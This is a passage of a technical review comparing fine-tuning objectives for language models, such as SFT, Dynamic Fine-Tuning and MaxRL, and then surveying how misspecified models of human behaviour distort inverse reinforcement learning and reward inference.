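IQLearn also produces a reward for each answer, which maximum likelihood does not. On summaries, the rank correlation between this reward and overlap with the human summary was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for the equivalent quantity from maximum likelihood. On mathematics problems the correlation was only 0.17, perhaps because only the final number determines whether an answer is correct. These rewards came from the version trained partly on generated text, so getting the most informative rewards took more compute.

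## Expert answers that a language model finds improbable

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is most useful where an expert does something the model would not have done by itself. The expert's answer there contains tokens to which the model assigns low probabilities, and log loss makes the model learn mostly from them. However, typing errors, odd phrasings and arbitrary choices of notation also have low probabilities. In 2025, several research groups gave all improbable tokens less weight, and their models' scores on mathematics problems rose sharply.

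### The SFT gradient as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derived such a method by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $r(x,y)$. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the model's probability for that answer, the gradient of the expected reward, called the policy gradient, is

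$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\big].$$

SFT has no rewards, only the expert's answer $y^*$, and it follows the gradient $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)$. To give this the same form, Wu and colleagues write it as a sum over every possible answer, with an indicator $\mathbf 1[y=y^*]$ that is 1 for the expert's answer and 0 for all others. They then multiply and divide each term by $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, which turns the sum into an average over answers drawn from the model:

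$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*|x)=\sum_y \mathbf 1[y=y^*]\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The SFT gradient is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's answer exactly and an extra factor of $1/\pi_\theta$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that answer. Wu and colleagues argue that this factor makes the gradient far too large when the expert's answer is improbable, and that this is a major reason why SFT generalises less well than reinforcement learning.

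Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the factor by multiplying the loss by the model's own probability. They do this separately for each token. With $p_t$ for the model's probability of the expert's token at position $t$, given the expert's earlier tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t .$$

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the weight is treated as a constant during training. Since $\nabla\log p_t=\nabla p_t/p_t$, each term has the gradient $-\nabla p_t$. This is the gradient of the loss $1-p_t$, which Ji and colleagues had obtained in 2023 as the extreme case of TaiLr, $\gamma=1$.

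Two earlier methods for text took a similar approach. GOLD, which Pang and He published in 2021, treats learning from demonstrations as reinforcement learning on a fixed data set. According to Wu and colleagues, it depends on the unknown distribution that produced the demonstrations, and assumes that each of the $N$ examples has probability $1/N$. GOLD weights text by the ratio of the model's probability to $1/N$, so it also gives improbable text less weight. MixCE, from 2023, combines forward and reverse cross-entropy to balance mode-covering and mode-seeking, according to *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

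### What the derivation proves

The rewriting is mathematically exact, but the factor $1/\pi_\theta$ only corrects for sampling from the model. Suppose the expert's answer has a probability of one in a million. A program that estimated the SFT gradient by sampling answers from the model would draw the expert's answer about once in a million attempts, and would then weight it by a million to make up for the attempts that contributed nothing. Its estimates would vary enormously. SFT avoids this by taking the expert's answer straight from the data set, with a weight of 1. The softmax also keeps the gradient with respect to each expert token's logit below 1, however improbable the token is. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim that the factor causes "gradient explosion", but the derivation does not support it.

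The derivation shows that the two methods have different objectives. SFT maximizes the log probability of the expert's answer, while reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward maximizes the probability itself. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.002 improves the SFT objective as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, but the second increase adds 400 times as much expected reward as the first. The derivation doesn't show which objective leads to better performance on new problems.

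The comparison with reinforcement learning is also weaker for single tokens than for whole answers. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) does the rewriting token by token, which in effect makes each token a separate task that rewards matching the expert's next token. The model always continues from the expert's text in these tasks, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it continues from its own text, and a program that checks mathematics answers accepts any route to the right result.

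Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each whole answer by its probability, as in the original derivation. If an answer has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its total probability is about $10^{-29}$, so training on it has practically no effect. With these weights, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.75 on average, compared with 15.92 before training. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead raised the score to 17.21, and weighting each token separately raised it to 31.58. The policy-gradient argument therefore does not explain the success of DFT, which depends on weighting tokens separately, a step Wu and colleagues took for numerical stability.

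### DFT's results on mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested each model on five benchmarks and averaged its accuracy over 16 attempts at every problem.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
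| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On AIME 2024, an American school competition, the larger Qwen model's accuracy was 6.68% before training, 2.48% after SFT and 8.56% after DFT. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these percentages correspond to about 32, 12 and 41 correct answers out of 480. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 before training, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT.

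DFT did better than SFT at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tested on the 1.5B model, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from shrinking the gradient, as a lower learning rate would. The quality of the solutions mattered more. When they trained the same model on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written and a program had checked, SFT scored 29.16 and DFT 38.19. With three passes through the data, SFT on these solutions did almost as well as DFT on the original ones.

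Another possible explanation is that DFT makes a model's answers less random, since the loss $1-p$ is lowest when a model always picks the most common option. Wu and colleagues generated all their test answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a long solution had many chances to include an implausible token. Lowering the temperature also makes answers less random and requires no training, so testing the SFT models at lower temperatures would show how much of DFT's advantage remains.

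Two of Wu and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. After DFT, most tokens in the training solutions had very high or very low probabilities, and those with the lowest were usually punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Connecting words often have several good alternatives, and $1-p$ pushes a model to concentrate its probability on one of them. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that a model learns better if it concentrates on substance rather than connecting words.

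The other result comes from training the 1.5B model on its own correct answers. Log loss gave an average score of 23.97, and DFT gave 35.43. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, scored 32.00. The model had written all the answers itself, so an expert's unfamiliar style cannot explain the gap between log loss and DFT.

DFT failed when the aim was to teach facts. On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions answerable from Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces answers to which the model already assigns high probability, so they recommend SFT for teaching new facts.

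### When log loss wins

Li and colleagues, who first released their study in October 2025, tested this idea with a family of losses:

$$f_a(p)=\frac{1-p^a}{a}.$$

This loss becomes log loss as $a$ approaches 0 and equals DFT's $1-p$ at $a=1$. The gradient on the observed token's logit has magnitude $p^a(1-p)$, which takes the following values.

| Loss | $p=0.001$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
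| Log loss ($a\to0$) | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $a=0.1$ | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| $a=0.5$ | 0.032 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| $a=1$ | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| $a=10$ | $10^{-30}$ | $9\times10^{-11}$ | 0.0005 |

Li and colleagues measured a model's prior ability on a task by the average probability it gave to the tokens of the training answers before fine-tuning. They compared log loss with $1-p$ on mathematics, medical questions and puzzles that require reading words drawn with keyboard characters. The table shows one model for each task.

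| Task and model | Average token probability | Before training | Log loss | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Word puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The loss $1-p$ did much better than log loss on mathematics and about as well on medicine, but it failed completely on the puzzles. Training with it lowered the average similarity score between the model's puzzle answers and the right ones from 45 to 10. The best value of $a$ was about 1 on mathematics and 0.1 on the puzzles, which was the lowest value that Li and colleagues tried apart from log loss itself.

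The better loss also depended on the model's size. On general instructions, log loss did better with a model of 3 billion parameters, and $1-p$ with one of 14 billion.

Average token probability measures how well a model predicts an expert's next token when it has the expert's earlier steps, so it can be high even when the model can't solve the problems itself. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.76 but solved under 1% of the test problems before training. The average is a practical guide to choosing a loss because a developer can compute it before training, but Li and colleagues warn that it can be misleading when the model is confidently wrong.

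Leaving out tokens with a probability below 0.2, which is similar to loss truncation but applied to individual tokens, worked about as well on mathematics as $1-p$. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.00 when trained with log loss, 32.04 with log loss and the cut-off, and 32.75 with $1-p$. Li and colleagues concluded that improbable tokens act mainly as noise when the model is already strong.

However, training only on the most probable tenth of tokens in the expert's solutions gave the strongest results. The model probably already predicted these tokens almost perfectly, so they could not have taught it much mathematics. This supports the view that part of the gain comes from making the model's answers less random.

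Li and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that log loss improves a weak model faster and $1-p$ improves a strong one faster. They measured improvement by the average chance that a token drawn from the model matches the true one. This equals one minus the average of $1-p$, so the result for strong models is unsurprising. The result for weak models is more informative. If the model's predictions are uniform, training on log loss initially lowers even the average of $1-p$ faster than training on $1-p$ does, because training on $1-p$ practically ignores tokens this improbable.

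### Independent tests of DFT

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same division between tasks. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions. ASFT is their version of DFT.

| Task | Training examples | Before training | SFT | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10,000 | 12.61 | 16.73 | 27.77 | 28.75 |
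| Mathematics | 100,000 | 12.61 | 19.15 | 26.04 | 30.50 |
| Medicine | 10,000 | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Medicine | 100,000 | 31.38 | 35.71 | 38.06 | 39.98 |

Training with DFT on 10,000 medical examples left the model worse than before, although with 100,000 examples DFT did better than SFT. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result to drift. DFT gives tokens more weight as they become more probable, so the model concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and moves away from the base model. ASFT counters this by adding a penalty of 0.05 times the forward KL from the base model to the new one. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT lowered its medical scores, so the penalty seems to help specifically by correcting DFT's drift.

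*PriFT* (2026) also found that DFT moves a model further from its pretrained state than SFT does, and proposed taking the loss weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. If each weight is the frozen model's probability for the expert's token, the loss is lowest when the trained model's probability for each token is proportional to that weight times the token's frequency among experts. Suppose experts and the pretrained model both use one word 60% of the time and another 40%. Log loss would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, the frozen weights would move them to 69% and 31%, and DFT would move them to 100% and 0%.

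DFT's advantage on mathematics was much smaller in Gan and colleagues' experiments. Over six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 28.5 before training, 46.8 after SFT and 49.7 after DFT. Both studies tested the models on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The DFT models scored about the same, 36.40 in Gan and colleagues' study and 38.13 in Wu and colleagues', but the SFT models scored 31.25 and 18.75. The untrained model's scores also differed, at 30.16 and 19.38, so the two groups probably tested their models differently. If DFT mainly reduces randomness, a difference in testing should affect SFT much more than DFT, which fits these scores, though other differences between the studies could also be responsible.

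Gan and colleagues' method lowers the weight of tokens whose probability is below a threshold and uses ordinary log loss for the rest. It also trains on a group of answers from the expert, a stronger model and the model itself, each with its own reward, so we cannot tell from its better scores how much the threshold helps.

In a controlled test on artificial data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT overfits less and can beat SFT when there is too little data for its difficulty, but that it fits highly complex data poorly. According to *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026), changing the loss is not enough for models already trained to follow instructions, because they write very differently from the training answers, so the paper's method also changes the data.

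### Target distributions and entropy

DFT reduces the weight of an improbable token without giving the model any alternative to learn. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, make this explicit by working out which distribution each loss pushes the model towards. If $\delta_y$ is the distribution that gives the expert's token a probability of 1, the target has the form

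$$Q=\gamma\,\delta_y+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the degree of trust in the expert's token, and $\tilde\pi$ determines how the rest of the probability is distributed. SFT sets $\gamma$ to 1. DFT sets it to the model's probability for the expert's token and uses the model's current predictions as $\tilde\pi$, so if that probability is 1%, the target for the token is only about 2%. As the probability approaches zero, the target approaches the model's existing prediction, whether the expert made a mistake or the model lacks the knowledge that the answer should teach.

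Xie and colleagues propose mixing in the predictions of a teacher model. Their $\tilde\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\eta}\,\pi_T^{\eta}$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $\eta$ sets its influence. If there are only two possible tokens and the teacher gives the expert's token a probability of 90%, setting $\eta$ to 0.5 raises the target for that token from 2% to 24%. Xie and colleagues report better results than existing methods in all ten combinations of data set and model they tested. But if the teacher also gives the expert's token a low probability, that token again has almost no effect.

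Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, look instead at how uncertain the model is at each position. In a sentence such as "The answer is essentially 5", the word "essentially" may be improbable because "basically" or "roughly" would do just as well. If the model expects a 6 with near certainty, the low probability of "5" indicates an error that matters. Yu and colleagues compare the rank $R$ of the expert's token in the model's list of predictions with the expected rank $\bar R=\sum_i i\,p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the token in place $i$. The weight on the log loss is

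$$w=2^{\,1/\log_2(\bar R+1)\,-\,1/\log_2(R+1)} .$$

This weight always lies between 0.5 and 2. If the expert's token ranks 1,000th and the model was almost certain of another token, $w$ is about 1.9. If the expected rank was 50 instead, $w$ is about 1.05. DFT would nearly ignore the token in both cases. Yu and colleagues report better mathematics scores with this weight than with methods that use only probability or only uncertainty. These gains are hard to reconcile with the view that improbable tokens are mostly noise for a strong model.

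Their method does not reliably tell noise from important errors, though. When they inserted noise tokens into training answers, the method ranked 26% of them among the most important tenth of tokens. Random ranking would have put 10% there. Weights based on probability alone put 40% there, and weights based on uncertainty alone put 55%.

### Maximum likelihood for answers that a program can check

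In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose restoring the $1/p$ weight for tasks such as mathematics, where the model writes its own solutions and a program checks the result. Here $p$ is the pass rate, the total probability of solutions that lead to the right result. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient $\nabla p$. Maximum likelihood follows $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, so it gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves.

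The pass rate adds up the probabilities of far too many solutions to compute, but its logarithm has a useful expansion:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, so it equals one minus "pass@k", the probability that at least one succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, maximum likelihood keeps all of them, and MaxRL, proposed by Tajwar and colleagues, keeps the first $T$. If the model makes $N$ attempts at a problem and $K$ of them succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ of the successful attempts and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by $K$ instead, and Tajwar and colleagues prove that the result equals, on average, the gradient of the first $N$ terms.

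The resulting weights on $\nabla p$ are 1 for reinforcement learning, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO, $\big(1-(1-p)^T\big)/p$ for MaxRL and $1/p$ for maximum likelihood.

| Pass rate | Reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL, $T=16$ | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to problems the model almost always solves and problems it almost never solves. Two follow-up papers, *RL2ML* (2026) and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also start from the $1/p$ weight.

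*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares reinforcement learning and MaxRL with exact maximum likelihood on image classification. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, so the expected reward was $p$, and maximizing it was equivalent to minimizing the loss $1-p$. Reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate, even with 1,024 attempts per image. Training with exact log loss brought steady improvement, and MaxRL came close to it when given enough attempts. The loss $1-p$ also failed on Li and colleagues' puzzles, because the model started with almost no ability.

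On mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did with 128. When a small model was trained for 50 passes on school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them after about 30. Larger Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL matched or beat those trained with GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. They also lost little or none of the variety in their solutions, so with a perfect checker to pick out right answers, they needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than the GRPO models.

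These results are consistent with the finding that DFT helps on mathematics, because $p$ means something different in the two methods. In DFT, a low $p$ means the model was unlikely to write the expert's exact token, which may be a mistake or one of many good choices, while in MaxRL it means the model rarely solves the problem in any way. The program checks every solution that MaxRL learns from, so a large weight on a rare success seldom magnifies an error, although a wrong argument can still reach the right result by luck. The $1/p$ weight therefore works well when a low $p$ reliably indicates something worth learning.

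MaxRL currently requires rewards of 0 or 1, and it gets no signal from a problem that the model never solves. The model can still learn what to do from an expert's answer to such a problem.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a new task can also damage abilities that a model already had. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on language models and robot controllers. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original one, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts tended to find the solutions closest to the original model, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far away.

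Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, almost always by its usual method, and uses the expert's method only 0.1% of the time. The closest model that always solves the problem keeps the original proportions among correct solutions. Its KL divergence from the original is $-\ln 0.3$, about 1.2 nats. The KL divergence for a model that always uses the expert's method is $-\ln 0.001$, about 6.9 nats.

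*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in its experiments, and points out that the usual account of KL divergence predicts the opposite. SFT minimises forward KL to the best policy for the task, which should preserve all of a model's modes, while reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which should abandon some of them.

To explain this, the paper simulated training with normal curves. SFT could forget less than reinforcement learning when the initial model had a single mode, but reinforcement learning forgot less when the initial model had several, as a language model probably does. This is probably because reverse KL can move one mode to the new task and leave the others in place, while forward KL takes probability from anywhere in the distribution to cover the new data.

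The source of the answers may matter more than the direction of KL. In the example with two methods, log loss on the model's own correct solutions minimises forward KL, yet it also leads to the closest model, 1.2 nats away. Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning usually change both the objective and the source of the answers. Early comparisons of behaviour cloning with adversarial imitation similarly changed both the divergence and the situations that the learner trained on.

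DFT changes the objective but keeps the expert's answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that it keeps a model in line with its pretraining, but *PriFT* and Zhu and colleagues both report more drift under DFT than this would imply. If forgetting grows with KL divergence, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, DFT should often cause more forgetting than SFT. Zhu and colleagues' test on 10,000 medical examples fits this prediction. They used MMLU questions to test knowledge beyond the training data, and accuracy fell from 30.5% to 26.7% under DFT but rose to 33.5% under SFT. With the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original state, accuracy rose to 46.4%.

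## Inferring what people want from behaviour the model calls nearly impossible

The methods described so far predict or copy what people do. But an assistant often needs to infer what a person wants, because copying their mistakes may not help them and new situations call for new actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so researchers have to assume something about how people turn rewards into actions.

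The usual assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational. Let $Q_\theta(s,a)$ be the total reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, if the parameters $\theta$ describe what they want. The model then gives the action the probability

$$\pi(a|s;\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

The rationality level $\beta$ plays the same role as the precision parameter in quantal response models. When $\beta$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and when it is very high, they nearly always take the best action. Reward inference by maximum likelihood selects the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable. For a single choice between two options, the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model used in most reward models.

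### Habits and false beliefs

Suppose option A is worth 5 more to someone than option B, and $\beta$ is 1. The model predicts that they will take B with a probability of $1/(1+e^5)$, or 0.7%. Out of habit, they take it 20% of the time. Maximum likelihood then estimates the gap in value as $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. This correctly ranks A above B, but the gap is less than a third of its true size. If getting A meant giving up something worth 2, an assistant that relied on this estimate would choose B, and the person would be 3 worse off.

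Suppose the person has the two options mixed up and always takes B. At the true gap, each record has a log loss of 5 nats, so the total for ten records is 50. At a gap of −5, the total is 0.07. The loss keeps falling as the gap becomes more negative, so the fitted preference for B grows without limit.

In both cases a single gap can fit the recorded frequencies, so the error does not come from the direction of KL. The direction matters only when one gap has to fit several situations. If habit affects half of the choices and the person takes B 0.7% of the time in the other half, forward KL gives a gap of 2.16 and reverse KL gives 3.19. Both are too low, and forward KL's is lower because it gives more weight to the habitual choices that the true reward makes improbable.

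### A small error in the model of the person

Every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one about this, measuring the model's error by the forward KL from the person's behaviour to the model's predictions.

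The discouraging theorem concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any data set and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every possible reward, but whose true reward parameters are far from the fitted ones. Each recorded action is also the one that person is most likely to take. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error exceeds half of the largest possible squared distance between two rewards, but the largest fraction that holds in general is a quarter, because a fitted value in the middle of the range from 0 to 1 can't be more than 0.5 from the truth.

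The proof constructs this person from the data. Their true reward is far from the fitted one, and they have a strong attraction, present only under the true reward, to tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the data set.

A version of their example shows how small the quirk can be. Actions run from 0 to 1, and people with $\theta$ near 0 tend to choose low ones while people with $\theta$ near 1 tend to choose high ones. The only recorded action is 0.99, so inference with the Boltzmann model gives a $\theta$ near 1. But suppose people with $\theta$ near 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in an interval around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide. Inference with a correct model would give a $\theta$ near 0. The forward KL between these people's behaviour and the assumed model is only about 0.01 nats.

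However, although the recorded action has the highest probability density, this person lands in that interval only about once in 1,700 choices. A smaller forward KL makes such a data set even rarer. Hong and colleagues similarly note that the construction is adversarial and that the recorded actions may not be representative. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every data set, but has little bearing on typical ones.

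### When the reward error is bounded

The encouraging theorem assumes that log-probabilities are strongly concave in the reward parameters. In other words, the log loss on any action, plotted against $\theta$, curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $c>0$. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the fitted one, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model, then

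$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s;\theta^*)\big).$$

The last step of the published proof averages over the choices of a person with the fitted parameters, although the data come from a person with the true ones. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The average log loss has its minimum at $\tilde\theta$, so it is higher at $\theta^*$ by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. This increase can't exceed the forward KL, because the log loss at $\theta^*$ equals the entropy of the person's choices plus that KL, and no model's log loss can be lower than the entropy. The argument requires strong concavity of the assumed model, which a researcher can check, but not of the person.

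In the choice between A and B, the curvature of the log loss is the product of the two options' probabilities, which approaches zero as the gap grows. The Boltzmann model therefore satisfies the assumption only if the researcher limits the gap in advance. With a limit of 5 in either direction, $c$ is 0.0066.

| How often the person takes B | Forward KL at the true gap | Actual error in the gap | Largest error the bound allows |
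|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0007 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.51 | 3.6 | 12 |

The bound is nearly exact for the small deviation. It is useless for the habit, because two gaps between −5 and 5 can't differ by more than 10 anyway.

Hong and colleagues also give a simple case in which concavity fails altogether. On a three-by-three grid, moving up from the centre is the best action if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The value of moving up is the same at $\theta = 2$ as at $\theta = 8$, so the likelihood can have two peaks, and a small error in the model of the person can determine which is higher.

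They derived further bounds for people who misjudge how the world works or care too little about the future. In both cases, the forward KL is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the factor can be very large. For misjudged dynamics it is $2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in their gridworld experiment, the factor is 75,000.

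### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and ten human players

Hong and colleagues also tested less contrived errors by simulating people with biases that the assumed model lacked. In three gridworlds of eight by four squares, a traveller could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop early at a waypoint worth 1. The inference method had to find the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The traveller had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. One group of simulated travellers underestimated that chance and headed for the goal too readily, while another undervalued the future and stopped at the waypoint too readily.

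The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some simulated players misjudged the strength of the thrusters, and others had not finished learning the game. Hong and colleagues inferred the position ten times, each time from 10,000 observations. In both games, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the forward KL, and small divergences never produced large errors.

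For the last experiment, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy on the pooled recordings by behaviour cloning. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The assumed model was a mixture that followed the cloned human policy with probability $\alpha$ and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As $\alpha$ increased, both the forward KL and the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

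This result is less reassuring than it looks, because a mixture that includes the human policy with weight $\alpha$ gives every human action at least $\alpha$ times its true probability. The forward KL therefore can't exceed $-\ln\alpha$, which is 2.3 nats when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The mixture works like a lapse term that already contains the human policy, so the experiment doesn't test models that are wrong in some other way and give real human actions almost no probability. The parameter was also a single number in each game, and much of the dispute over these results is about that.

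### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which modelling errors still allow correct conclusions when data are unlimited. If the only aim is to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model tolerates any error as long as, in each situation, the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This covers someone who takes B 20% of the time but not someone who always takes B. The simpler assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no errors.

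Ranking every policy correctly is much harder. The only error the Boltzmann model can tolerate here is a wrong value of $\beta$, which multiplies all the inferred gaps in value by the same factor and so keeps the ranking the same. A habit changes some gaps and not others. Suppose A, B and C are worth 5, 4 and 0, and the person takes them 60%, 15% and 25% of the time. The model correctly puts A first but ranks C above B, so an assistant using it will pick C, the worst option, when A is sold out.

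*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the ranking can be. Its distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. By this measure, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is safe against small changes in behaviour. Someone who takes A 50.1% of the time appears to prefer it by 0.004, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points reverses that apparent preference. The distance is then at its maximum of 1, although the person hardly cares either way. This measures the ranking fairly but exaggerates the harm, unless the nearly indifferent choice is the only one the assistant will make.

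An error in the discount factor is more troubling. If each situation $s$ is given any number $\Phi(s)$, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ never changes which policies are better, because the additions cancel over time. But they cancel only for the right $\gamma$. If the person's discount factor is 0.99, the assumed one is 0.98 and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some situation, then entering that situation leaves a reward of 10 that doesn't cancel. $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, which let Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in $\gamma$, however small, there is a true reward for which the inferred one is about as wrong as an unrelated reward. The same holds for errors about how actions change the world.

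This seems to contradict the bounds of Hong and colleagues, which shrink as these errors shrink. The two analyses make different assumptions about the reward. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, everything about it is known except one number. Skalse and Abate allow any function of situations and actions, so $\Phi$ can be very large, and they acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters. By that measure, a tiny reward is close to its negative, which recommends the opposite behaviour, and doubling a reward moves it far away without changing the behaviour it recommends.

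A researcher who already knows the form of the reward can therefore expect better models of people to give better estimates. This isn't guaranteed when the reward could be nearly anything, though worst-case theorems don't show how often the bad cases occur.

### Options the person never considered

An inference method can also get a person's preferences wrong because it assumes the wrong set of options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging because they don't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This is like the example of the person who always takes B, except that the shopper misses an option rather than holding a false belief.

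Freedman and colleagues simulated the problem on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from their choice set, and a robot inferred the reward using a different set. The researchers drew the sets at random from routes that would be optimal under some reward, with 24 cases of each type. Regret is how much less true reward the robot got than a robot that knew the real choice set.

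| Was the best route open to the person? | Robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one type of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. The median regret was 0 for every type. The mean in the last row is high because a few cases had very large regret, and one of them, at 24.7, accounts for half of that mean.

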